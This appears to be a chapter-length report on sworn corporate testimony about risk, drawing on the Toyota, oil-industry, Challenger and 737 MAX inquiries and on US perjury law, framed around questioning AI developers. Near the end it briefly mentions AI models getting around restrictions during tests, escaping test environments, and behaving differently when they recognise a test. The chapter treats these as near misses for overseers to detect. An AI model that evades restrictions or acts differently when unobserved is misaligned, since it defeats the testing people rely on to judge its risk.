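Four people died near San Diego in August 2009 when the accelerator of a borrowed Lexus caught on a floor mat. The driver was an off-duty highway patrol officer, and a passenger's emergency call made the crash national news. Toyota recalled millions of cars over their floor mats that autumn, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 because their accelerator pedals could stick. Some drivers and engineers suspected a fault in the electronics or software connecting the pedal to the engine, which repairs to mats and pedals would not fix.

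Two House committees questioned Toyota's executives on consecutive days in February 2010. James Lentz, who ran the company's American sales business, testified that Toyota was confident its electronic throttle had no problem. When members asked whether the recalls would completely solve unintended acceleration, he answered, "Not totally." Akio Toyoda, the parent company's president, said the next day that he was absolutely confident in the design of the electronic system.

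There was little evidence for that confidence at the time. Henry Waxman, who had chaired the 1994 tobacco hearing, complained that Toyota was relying on a consultant's report based on tests of only a handful of vehicles. David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, testified that he had created a fault in a Toyota's pedal circuit that made the engine race without the car's computer recording an error. Toyota replied that he had rewired the car in a way that would not happen on the road, and that other companies' cars reacted similarly.

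The best-known internal document is an email that Irv Miller, Toyota's head of public affairs in the United States, sent on 16 January 2010, five days before the pedal recall. A colleague had advised against mentioning mechanical failures because the company had not yet determined the cause. Miller replied that Toyota had a mechanical problem with some pedals and was not protecting its customers by keeping quiet. "The time to hide on this one is over," he wrote. The Associated Press published the email in April, after Toyota had given it to federal investigators among other papers.

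An internal presentation from July 2009, which Toyota gave to Congress, listed a limited recall of floor mats among the company's "wins" and put the savings at more than $100 million. The presentation and Miller's email both make Toyota look bad, but neither contradicts what Lentz and Toyoda swore about the electronics. Miller was writing candidly to a colleague, and he wanted to disclose a mechanical fault. If anything, his email suggests that people inside Toyota believed the company's account of the cause.

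Congress then asked for an independent test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brought in engineers from NASA. Over ten months, they examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, though NASA added that this did not prove an electronic cause was impossible. NHTSA also checked data recorders from crashed cars. In more than half of the cases it reviewed, the recorders showed no sign of braking, which suggests that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

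In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million over a 2007 crash. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed as she left a highway, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the software engineer Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs after studying the company's source code. He said that one corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the car's safeguards might not catch it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed that the car's main memory was protected against such errors. Toyota's lawyers answered that nobody had shown this happening in Bookout's car, or in any real crash. After the verdict, the two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

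Barr and NASA contradict each other less than the verdict suggests. Barr described a way the software could fail. NASA had looked for such failures and found none, but declined to rule them out. Neither traced an actual crash to the software. The confidence Toyoda expressed under oath was probably justified for most of the crashes that had alarmed the public, but it was stronger than the testing available in February 2010 could support.

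Toyota did mislead consumers about the mechanical defects, which involved floor mats and sticking pedals. It admitted this in March 2014, when it agreed to pay $1.2 billion. In late 2009 it had told the public that its floor-mat recall addressed the root cause of unintended acceleration, although it already knew about the pedals and had left some cars with similar mat problems out of the recall. The settlement included no allegation that Toyota had hidden an electronic fault. A committee would therefore have been wrong to treat the Miller email as proof that Toyota's denial of an electronic fault was false, or to trust the company about the pedals because it accepted that denial.

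The settlement's statement of facts also describes a decision that Toyota tried to keep out of its files. In the autumn of 2009, Toyota cancelled a planned improvement to the pedals of American cars, partly because the regulator might notice the change. Managers had the order passed on by word of mouth and told people not to write about it. A demand for documents could easily have missed the order, and in that case investigators would have needed a witness who remembered it.

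### The oil companies and climate change

On 28 October 2021 the House Oversight Committee questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP America, Shell Oil and two business groups. Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who chaired the committee, compared the hearing to the 1994 tobacco hearing. She and her colleagues wanted to know whether the companies had misled the public about global warming and would stop paying for efforts to block climate policy.

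The oil executives answered differently from the tobacco executives. They accepted that climate change was real and that burning their products contributed to it, but denied having misled anyone. Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, testified that the company's statements had been truthful and consistent with the scientific understanding of the time. When Maloney asked the witnesses to pledge not to fund opposition to emissions cuts, none made that pledge.

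Maloney complained that the companies had sent mostly public material, and she issued subpoenas a few days after the hearing. The companies handed over many pages during the following year. Some concerned recent lobbying and publicity. In 2019, for instance, ExxonMobil wanted an industry group to remove a reference to the Paris climate agreement from a statement because the reference might commit the company to advocating the agreement's goals. This was useful evidence of how sincerely the company supported the agreement, but it did not show how much warming anyone at ExxonMobil expected.

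Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and did not continue the investigation. Democratic staff finished it with the Senate Budget Committee, which their party still controlled, and published a joint report in April 2024 called *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*. They wrote that the companies did not dispute privately that they had understood the link between fossil fuels and warming since at least the 1960s. They also accused the companies of withholding documents and blacking out large parts of others. The report quotes the companies' own papers, but staff of one party chose the quotations, and no judge heard the companies' side.

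Exxon's forecasts of global warming had come out years earlier. In 2015 reporters at Inside Climate News published internal papers from the late 1970s and early 1980s, some obtained from former employees. Journalists working with the Los Angeles Times and Columbia University found more papers in archives in Texas and Calgary. Exxon's scientists had already published other forecasts in academic journals.

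Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested these forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, published in *Science* in January 2023. They compared the temperature projections that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. The average projection was about 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade.

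They also calculated a skill score, where 100 per cent means a perfect forecast and zero means a forecast no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The Exxon projections averaged about 72 per cent, roughly as good as those of independent scientists from the same period. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders could check a company's internal risk estimates against what happened, but they needed decades of temperature records.

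Woods's answer was therefore partly right. The company's scientists had agreed with scientists elsewhere, and many had said so in print, but the company had often told the public something else through its executives and advertisements. Lee Raymond, then Exxon's chief executive, said in a 1997 speech in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than twenty years before, and in 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement headlined "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil rejects the charge of deception and says its critics have misrepresented internal debates. The forecasts were not well hidden, and most of the dispute is about why the company's public messages did not match them.

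New York's attorney general brought a narrower claim, accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules. Her lawyers used the company's internal papers and questioned its former chief executive, Rex Tillerson, at trial. In December 2019 the judge ruled that she had not proved her case, but he wrote that nothing in his decision excused the company from responsibility for contributing to climate change.

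### What famous cases leave out

| | GM | Toyota | Oil companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question under oath | Did the engineer know of a change to the switch? Why was the recall so late? | Could the electronics cause sudden acceleration? | Had the companies misled the public about the climate? |
| Answer | The engineer said no; the chief executive deferred to an investigation | Confident that they could not | No; past statements matched the science of the time |
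| Contrary evidence | The engineer's signed approval from 2006 | None on the electronics from inside the company; emails on faulty pedals | Internal forecasts of warming alongside public doubt |
| Where it came from | A lawsuit and a comparison of two switches, then documents given to Congress | Documents given to federal investigators | Mostly journalists, archives and scientific journals |
| Later findings | GM admitted failing to disclose the defect | NASA found no electronic cause; a jury disagreed in one case; Toyota admitted misleading statements about mats and pedals | Democratic staff alleged deception; a judge rejected a narrower claim about investors |

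Files revealed more than hearings did about what the three companies had kept quiet, but some of the most useful evidence came from physical tests and measurements. Hood compared two switches, NASA tested the throttles, and climate scientists measured the temperature. Without these checks, it would have been much harder to tell whether a denial was honest or an internal memo was accurate.

We cannot infer from these cases how often companies hide what they know. A scandal usually becomes famous because an incriminating file has surfaced. The tobacco cases are well known for this reason, as are the Boeing and Meta cases discussed later. Suppose 100 companies deny a danger under oath and ten are lying. If damaging files surface at five of the ten, people will remember five exposed denials. If fifty are lying and files still surface at only five, people will also remember five, even though the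 rate of lying is five times as high.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A company that truthfully denies a danger gives reporters little to write about, so people forget honest denials. They might also have forgotten Toyota's denial about its electronics if the company had not misled people about its pedals.

There seems to be no systematic study of how often companies' sworn denials turn out to be false. Two studies of large numbers of government investigations measured the investigations' effects instead. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler counted the days of congressional hearings into alleged executive branch misconduct from 1953 to 2006. They found that twenty more days of such hearings in a month were associated with a drop of about 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval rating. Paul Light's *Government by Investigation* (2014) rated the effects of 100 major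 investigations by Congress and presidents between 1945 and 2012. He chose them for their importance, so the sample leaves out the many inquiries that found little.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems left by a disgraced predecessor. The paper compares how much fraud came to light at these companies and at similar ones that had used other auditors, and concludes that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes out. That figure does not apply directly to safety risks, because financial accounts follow common rules and auditors inspect them every year.

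A similar study of testimony would have to start with hearings instead of scandals. Researchers could list every sworn corporate denial of a danger over twenty years, including the forgotten ones, and look up what later emerged about each. They would still struggle to judge denials by companies whose files nobody had opened, because a false denial might never have been contradicted. For the same reason, the lack of an embarrassing memo from a frontier developer is weak evidence of candour until someone outside the company has searched its files.

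## Has an inquiry ever obtained an organisation's own odds of disaster?

Outsiders could later check Exxon's internal temperature forecasts, but the forecasts became public mainly through journalists and scientific journals. Two American inquiries came closer to obtaining the odds of a disaster, though neither got its number from an executive's answer at a public hearing. In 1986 a member of the commission on the space shuttle Challenger asked NASA staff to write down the chance that the shuttle's engines would cause a flight to fail. In 2019 a House committee published a government forecast of how many more Boeing 737 MAX aircraft would crash if nobody fixed them.

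### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol made the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers.

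The commission learned about the engineers' objections because Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project at Thiokol, volunteered the information at a closed meeting on 10 February. He disclosed that Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold and had then reversed its advice. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, recalled in a lecture that McDonald came to the meeting "on his own" (Feynman, 1987).

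Four days later the commission questioned the people involved. According to the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Rogers first said that the session was too informal for an oath, but soon swore in nine Thiokol employees together because leaving them unsworn might look odd later. NASA had not recorded the crucial conference call, so the commission asked for everyone's notes. One member, Eugene Covert, wanted to compare them and "see if they all attended the same meeting". The commission later set a deadline for handing over notes and memos, just before the public hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Trying to Reconstruct Launching Dispute*.

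The call took place on the evening of 27 January. Forecasters expected about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (-3 Celsius) at launch time, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees (12 Celsius). Thiokol's engineers feared that rubber stiffened by the cold would seal too slowly, and recommended not launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

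Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued hardest against launching, testified that someone on the call had asked him to quantify his concerns. "I couldn't quantify it," he said. "I had no data to quantify it." The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* also quotes Lund's explanation for changing his mind. He said Thiokol normally had to show that the motor was ready to fly, but that evening its staff had tried to prove it would not work and couldn't.

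Feynman pointed out the problem with this standard when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of the joints held on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers were worried about a probability of failure and could not prove that failure was certain. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, another Thiokol employee on the call, still described the demand as impossible to meet.

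Witnesses also disagreed about what people had believed. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, took an earlier call that afternoon as advice to delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into on the same call. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, testified that the formal reviews before the flight had covered the O-ring concern up to the highest level. The commission found from the records that the reviews for this flight did not mention it.

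A Thiokol official told the Los Angeles Times that 15 engineers had remained opposed after four managers overruled them. Boisjoly remembered that only he and one colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer may stay opposed without speaking up.

Boisjoly wrote in *Post-Disaster Treatment*, published by the Online Ethics Center, that company lawyers had told the witnesses to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice. Boisjoly also upset a company lawyer by giving a commission member a packet of his memos. He later found that Thiokol had shut him out of most of the redesign work. If the three men had followed the lawyers' advice, the inquiry would have learned much less about the call. Even with their cooperation, it learned that the engineers had objected but not how likely they thought a disaster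 was.

### Feynman's written poll

Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed as much about other parts of the shuttle. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had already told him about one large disagreement. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city.

Ullian began with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F of the commission's report, that 1 in 50 might be fairer for a mature rocket, because early flights expose design errors that engineers then fix. Very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Ullian settled on about 1 in 100. Senior NASA officials told him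 the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Ullian told Feynman about this at Marshall. During the same visit, Feynman asked about the shuttle's three main engines, which were separate from the solid boosters. He had requested a meeting with only engineers, but managers were there too, with a 123-page presentation. After two hours they had covered 20 pages.

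Feynman asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood answered, "No, of course not," and added that he had trained as an engineer. Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines.

The three engineers used different technical language, but all gave roughly 1 in 200. Lovingood had written "Cannot quantify", followed by a description of the studies and checks that determine reliability. Feynman told him he had "weaseled", because he had described how NASA reached its confidence but not what that confidence was. Lovingood then said "100 percent". The engineers looked astonished, and he added "minus epsilon", meaning minus a very small amount. Feynman asked how small, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

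The written answers mattered because each engineer committed to a figure before hearing the manager's. If Feynman had asked the group aloud and Lovingood had spoken first, the engineers might have hesitated to contradict him by a factor of 500. The follow-up questions mattered too, because a member of Congress with five minutes at a hearing would probably have got no further than "cannot quantify". Feynman could explain exactly what was missing and had time to keep asking.

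It was a working meeting, and nothing in Feynman's account suggests that anyone was under oath. He had found formal questioning uncomfortable. When he asked Lund at a public session, "Don't you understand the principles of probability?", he felt as though he were taking part in the Inquisition.

Appendix F gives a wider set of estimates than the poll:

| Who | Chance of failure per flight | Cause of failure |
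|---|---|---|
| Ullian, range safety officer | About 1 in 100 | Rocket failure, based on past flights |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 (about 1 in 200 in Feynman's lecture) | Main engines |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine maker | 1 in 10,000 | Main engines |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | Main engines |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | Main engines |

The two figures for Marshall's engineers differ slightly. Feynman wrote the appendix within months of the meeting and gave the lecture the following year, so his memory may have slipped, or the appendix may draw on other interviews.

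The table also shows that Rocketdyne's engineers were much closer to NASA's management than to the engineers at Marshall, so the disagreement was not simply between honest engineers and deluded managers. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine best, but their company also sold it, and it is hard to tell which of these affected their answer more.

Feynman made his own rough estimate of the risk from the shuttle's engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that running time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Having three engines raises the risk, but some failures would be confined to one engine, and the shuttle could abort the mission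 using the other two. He concluded that unknown problems alone made the risk to the mission at least 1 in 500, and that known but unsolved problems would add to it.

He found no such trouble with the shuttle's computers and software, where engineers and managers communicated well and had not relaxed their standards. This makes his findings about the engines more convincing, because he was evidently willing to report that a part of NASA worked properly.

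The commission's report nearly omitted these estimates. Feynman sent his paper to the commission's executive director, who said he would show it to everyone. Feynman later discovered that the other members had not seen it, and threatened to take his name off the main report unless the paper appeared as an appendix in the version he had approved. The commission published it after a compromise over an unrelated recommendation.

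### What the shuttle's record can settle

The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA lost the vehicle on two of those flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. Appendix F reported that estimates of the odds of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management.

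Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight was almost certainly far too optimistic. Challenger's loss was the reason for asking, so it is fairer to count only the 110 flights that followed, one of which ended in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in those flights would have been about 1 in 900 if management was right, and about two in three if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. Over all 135 flights, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million on management's estimate and about 39 per cent on the engineers'.

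Two losses are too few to show that the engineers were exactly right. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed as NASA redesigned the booster joints and other parts.

The flight record also can't show who was right in the huge disagreement that Feynman's poll found inside NASA. He had asked about the main engines, which caused neither shuttle loss. Columbia broke up on its return because foam had damaged its wing during launch. If the risk was 1 in 200 per flight, there was about an even chance that 135 flights would pass without an engine destroying a shuttle, and if it was 1 in 100,000, this was nearly certain.

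NASA's managers may also have believed their figure. An internal NASA study from 1985 argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He later suggested that senior managers had exaggerated what the shuttle could do in order to win money from Congress, and had preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties so that they could sound more honest. He called this only a theory, and said that many people had told him it was wrong.

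### The regulator's forecast for the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. In this crash and a later one, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The sensor measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

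The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, sent airlines an emergency directive on 7 November. The agency told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, but did not mention MCAS. It then estimated the remaining risk with its usual method for transport aircraft, finishing on 3 December.

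FlightGlobal reported that the calculation assumed nobody would fix MCAS and 4,800 of the aircraft would eventually fly. It also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. The result was as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019) gave the period as the next few decades. This was an expected number of crashes, not the probability of one, but it was specific enough to challenge.

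The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. If about 350 of the aircraft were in service that winter and each would fly for 30 years, the forecast of fifteen crashes across the whole fleet implied only about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in those three months. A single crash cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it suggests that the real risk was higher.

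The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened an investigation within days. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes 12 letters requesting records and an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The FAA's forecast was among the agency's records. The chairman, Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, revealed it at a hearing on 11 December 2019, a year after the FAA completed it. In his statement (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2019), he called the assumption about crews "tragically wrong".

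The main witness was Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA after both crashes. Aerospace America reported that he defended the decision not to ground the aircraft in December 2018 on the grounds that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quoted DeFazio's reply that the FAA had "rolled the dice" with travellers' safety. Because members had the calculation in front of them, they could argue about the agency's decision and its assumption without having to ask Dickson to remember how worried the agency had been.

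### What Boeing's own files contained

The forecast of 15 crashes came from the regulator, not Boeing. The House committee's account of Boeing's files includes a worrying test result and several judgements about risk, but the evidence it gives on these points includes no comparable estimate by Boeing of how many aircraft would crash.

In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the outcome "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

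In its forecast, the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 airline crews would react correctly within 10 seconds, which Boeing's own test pilot had failed to do in a simulator. If the number of crashes rose in proportion to the share of crews who reacted too slowly, a failure rate of 5 in 100 would have meant about 75 crashes instead of 15. One pilot in one simulator session cannot establish the right rate, but the result would have given the FAA good reason to question its assumption.

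Boeing relied less on numbers when it assessed sensor failure. In a presentation on 17 December 2018, it told the FAA that its engineers had identified the danger of false data from a single sensor but had not analysed it in their assessment of single and multiple failures, "per Engineering judgment". They had also considered the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, but did not test this in the simulator because they judged it "extremely improbable", a phrase regulators normally use for events expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The engineers had judged repeated activation of MCAS to be no worse than a single activation, but on the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times.

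Boeing maintained that none of this broke the rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in early 2019, but the committee claimed in its fact sheet that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Democratic staff wrote the committee's final report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgements of motive, but much less so about the reaction time, which comes from Boeing's documents.

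Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified to the Senate on 29 October 2019 and to the House committee the next day. "We made mistakes," he told the senators. He also said Boeing would have decided differently after the first crash if it had known what it had since learned. These were substantial admissions, but they included no estimate of how much danger Boeing had thought it was accepting.

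They also do not show who at Boeing knew about the simulator result. Michael Teal, the aircraft's former chief project engineer, told committee staff that he learned of it only while preparing for his interview in May 2020. If that is true, even a sincere answer from one of the programme's most senior engineers would have left out a fact that the company had recorded at least six times.

### What made a number obtainable

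The FAA routinely calculated such risks, so its number already existed and the committee only had to request the right records. NASA had moved away from this practice for crewed flights, and the 1985 study described "engineering judgment" as an alternative to numerical probability. A demand for documents about the main engines might therefore have produced plenty of test results but no agreed figure. Feynman got a figure by asking individual technical staff for their opinion.

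The wording of Feynman's question also helped. On the eve of the launch, Boisjoly was asked for data to justify his concern, in front of customers who disliked his conclusion. Feynman asked each person what they thought the probability was. An engineer can answer that honestly with incomplete data, and no launch depended on the answer. We do not know what Boisjoly would have written if someone had asked him for his own estimate on 27 January, but it might have been more useful than "I couldn't".

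Both numbers also concerned a well-defined event. Feynman specified a flight failure caused by the engines. The FAA's number covered fatal crashes from one fault in one type of aircraft, over a stated fleet and lifetime. Asking whether the shuttle or the 737 MAX was "safe" would have let the witness choose what to measure and how much risk was acceptable.

Finally, the questioners could check the answers against other evidence. Feynman had Ullian's count of failed rockets and a record of cracked turbine blades, so he could see that 1 in 100,000 was implausible without waiting for more shuttle flights. Without that evidence, Lovingood's answer would have been one of four opinions. The House committee could compare the FAA's 10-second assumption with Boeing's simulator test.

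### Where the comparison with AI weakens

An investigator could put Feynman's question to the staff of a frontier developer, but would find the answers much harder to judge. Ullian had nearly 2,900 rocket flights to count. No AI system has yet caused mass death or permanently escaped human control, so there is no comparable record of failures to check estimates against. If one employee wrote 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, the investigator could show that they disagreed but could not use past catastrophes to refute either answer. An executive who declines to give a number, as AI company witnesses did in 2026, is also harder to press when nobody has a base rate.

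The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance. Feynman noted that a run of flights without a failure tells us little more than that the chance of failure on each flight is probably less than one divided by the number of flights. Even that assumes the next flight will be like the earlier ones, but AI developers keep releasing more capable models and giving them more to do.

However, worn seals and cracked blades had given the shuttle engineers reasons to worry before Challenger, even though no shuttle had been lost in the 24 earlier flights. Feynman argued that if a failure is reasonably likely, near misses should appear first. AI developers can also look for near misses, such as a model getting around a restriction during a test. But while engineers could measure how far a crack had grown and test how long a blade lasted before it broke, nobody has a similar way to convert misbehaviour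 in a test into the odds of a catastrophe. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently outside it.

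## How strongly does an oath push a witness toward the truth?

An AI executive who gives a low estimate of catastrophic risk knows that nobody can check it against a record of past catastrophes. An oath might still lead the executive to answer honestly, because lying under oath can lead to prison and people may find it harder to lie after promising not to. The threat of prison seems weak when the question is about a belief or a probability. Experiments suggest that promises make people more honest, but the participants had only small sums at stake.

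### Lying is a crime with or without an oath

Perjury is a crime under section 1621 of Title 18 of the US Code. A prosecutor must prove that the witness took an oath and wilfully made a false statement on a material matter. The statute covers a statement that the witness "does not believe to be true" (U.S. Code, *Perjury*, 2024), so an honest mistake is not perjury. A statement is material if it could influence the body hearing it, even if nobody believed it. An old rule also requires a second witness or other independent evidence of the lie. Section 1623, a separate statute for courts and grand juries, drops that rule.

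Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, with or without an oath. A 1995 Supreme Court decision stopped prosecutors from using it for lies to Congress, and Congress restored that power the next year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments 18 USC 1001*. For statements to Congress, the U.S. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limits the section to administrative matters and to "any investigation or review" by a committee or other congressional office. A general hearing on a bill might fall outside that phrase, in which case the oath would matter a good deal.

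An oath adds less at an investigative hearing, because perjury and unsworn false statements under section 1001 both carry up to five years in prison. Companies can also commit either crime in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) notes that courts have convicted corporations under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjured testimony. The fine for an organisation can reach $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

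Neither statute requires a witness to volunteer information. Section 1001 covers concealment only if another law required the person to disclose the fact. If nobody asks about a worrying test result, an executive can usually leave it out without committing a crime.

### Literally true answers

The leading case on evasive testimony is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had sought protection from its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. That was true, but he had himself held an account in Geneva for nearly five years.

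A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the answer might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". But the statute punishes people for stating what they believe to be false, and Bronston had only implied something false. The lawyer could have exposed the evasion with one more question. Burger also worried that a broader rule would frighten honest witnesses, who often miss the point of a question under pressure.

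The decision makes the questioner responsible for noticing an evasion. That is easier in a day-long deposition than in five minutes at a hearing.

Despite *Bronston*, a direct and false answer is still perjury even if the witness later thinks of an unstated assumption that would make it true, according to *Perjury Cases*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors. An answer to a hopelessly ambiguous question cannot support a conviction, but the Congressional Research Service found that courts often tolerate some ambiguity.

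Witnesses can also protect themselves with a few common phrases. Suppose a senator asks an executive whether any employee warned that a model might escape its test environment, and the company's files contain such a warning from eight months earlier.

If the executive answers "I don't know", a prosecutor has to prove that the executive knew about the warning when testifying. A reply from the executive to the employee would be strong evidence. The executive's name on a long list of recipients would be much weaker evidence, because people leave emails unread.

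To convict an executive of falsely saying "I don't recall", a prosecutor must prove that the executive once knew about the warning and still remembered it at the hearing. The U.S. Department of Justice lists circumstances that could help prove this, such as a short gap between the event and the testimony, or signs that the witness remembered other things from the same time or mentioned the event soon after testifying. The prosecutor doesn't need a second witness. A gap of eight months would make the case easier to prove than the seven years between the GM engineer's signature and his deposition.

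"I believe nobody did" is false only if the executive believed that somebody had. The warning proves that an employee was worried, but the prosecutor also has to connect it to what the executive believed. Prosecutors gave up on the case against the tobacco executives partly because this is hard to do.

An executive who answers "Not to my knowledge" may still have had suspicions or heard rumours. The prosecutor must prove that the executive actually knew of a warning, and may have to argue that hearing of one second-hand counts as knowledge. Under section 1001, courts treat a person who deliberately avoided learning what was probably true as if they knew it. It would still be hard to convict an executive who simply never asked what the testers had found.

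Honest witnesses also say "I don't recall." An executive who receives hundreds of emails a day should say it when it is true, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that someone is hiding something.

### How often do prosecutors bring charges?

In a 2007 law review article, *The Perjury Paradox*, P. J. Meitl found only six convictions for lying to Congress since the 1940s. Verdict's legal commentary *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying to Congress* (2013) reported little change since then. It cited the case of the baseball player Roger Clemens, whom the government had accused of lying to Congress about steroids. His first trial ended in a mistrial, and the second jury acquitted him.

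Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in March 2013 that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. He was answering Ron Wyden, who had questioned the tobacco executives in 1994. Leaked documents showed within three months that the answer was wrong. Clapper later said he had misunderstood the question, and prosecutors never charged him.

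The investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election led to two convictions for lying to Congress. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to two committees about when work on a proposed tower in Moscow had stopped. In 2019 a jury convicted Trump's adviser Roger Stone of several crimes, including falsely telling a House committee that he did not have certain written messages. Trump later pardoned Stone. Both men lied about past events that had left written records, and such lies are much easier to prove than lies about a private opinion of risk.

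Prosecutors have recently brought more of these cases, without much success. A grand jury indicted the former FBI director James Comey in September 2025 over his testimony to Congress. A judge threw the case out because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump foes*), without deciding whether Comey had lied. The government appealed. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reports that two of the three judges at the September 2026 hearing appeared to agree that the appointment doomed the case.

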